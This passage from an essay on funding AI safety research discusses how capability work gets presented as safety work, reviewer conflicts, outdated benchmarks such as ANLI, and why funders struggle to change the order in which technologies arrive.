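Applicants can learn to give the answers a funder wants. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. They also think people tend to accept research from safety teams or well-known safety researchers as safety work by default. A funder could have someone who doesn't know the applicants' names judge the spillover, while other reviewers assess whether the team can do the work.

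Reviewers may also have ties to the applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation lets its advisers and affiliates apply for grants, and says external reviewers play an important role in those cases. But in a small field, external reviewers may be the applicants' former colleagues or competitors.

A funder who asks all five questions will still miss some spillover, because researchers take what they learn into later work. Noam Brown's work on games helped to convince him that models should think for longer, and a funder couldn't have predicted that by reviewing Cicero's code or scoring rule. A funder could ask where team members are likely to work next, but the answers would be speculative, and it would be unfair to reject researchers for jobs they might take.

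Test results can also become outdated. Ren and colleagues discuss ANLI, a language benchmark built from examples that fooled the best models of the time. It may once have measured something distinct, but its correlation with general capability is now 81.5%. A promise-keeping benchmark that looks independent of capability this year might correlate with it next year.

### Why timing is hard to influence

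The five questions mostly help a funder anticipate a technology's effects, and even a funder with good answers may be unable to change which technology arrives first. The approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of their earlier paper, still depends on people being able both to anticipate a technology's effects and to change its timing.

People often learn what protection they need only after something goes wrong. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course gives the example of seat belts, whose importance might have been hard to predict before the first car accidents. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a wider tension between understanding a technology and still being able to control it. According to the article, societies have managed risks better when they understood the causes well, or when the research itself was the source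 of danger. Bargaining research has neither advantage, since its effects are unclear and most of the danger would come from systems that companies deploy later.

AI also changes quickly compared with the pace of grants. A project under the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 rules could start up to a year after the application deadline and last two years, so its final results might come three years after the funder assessed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month. It says, for example, that rules based on the computing power used for training may become less effective, because developers can now also improve results by using more computing power when a model answers. A funder's estimates of q and d could become outdated in the same way.

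Changing the timing is even harder when others can continue the work. In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) argues that uncertainty and unevenly distributed resources make regulating new technologies a severe collective action problem. Charities face a smaller version of this problem. If one rejects a self-play environment but a company funds it a month later, the refusal delays the work by only a month. Funders have more influence over protective work that nobody else would pay for.

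That influence doesn't necessarily end once a harmful ability has spread. In the first version of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that changing the order in which technologies are developed may still help late in the spread of a harmful one. General models can already haggle and persuade, so refusing to fund another strong negotiator won't make those skills unavailable. A better lie detector or a reliable way to verify commitments could still reduce the harm those skills do.
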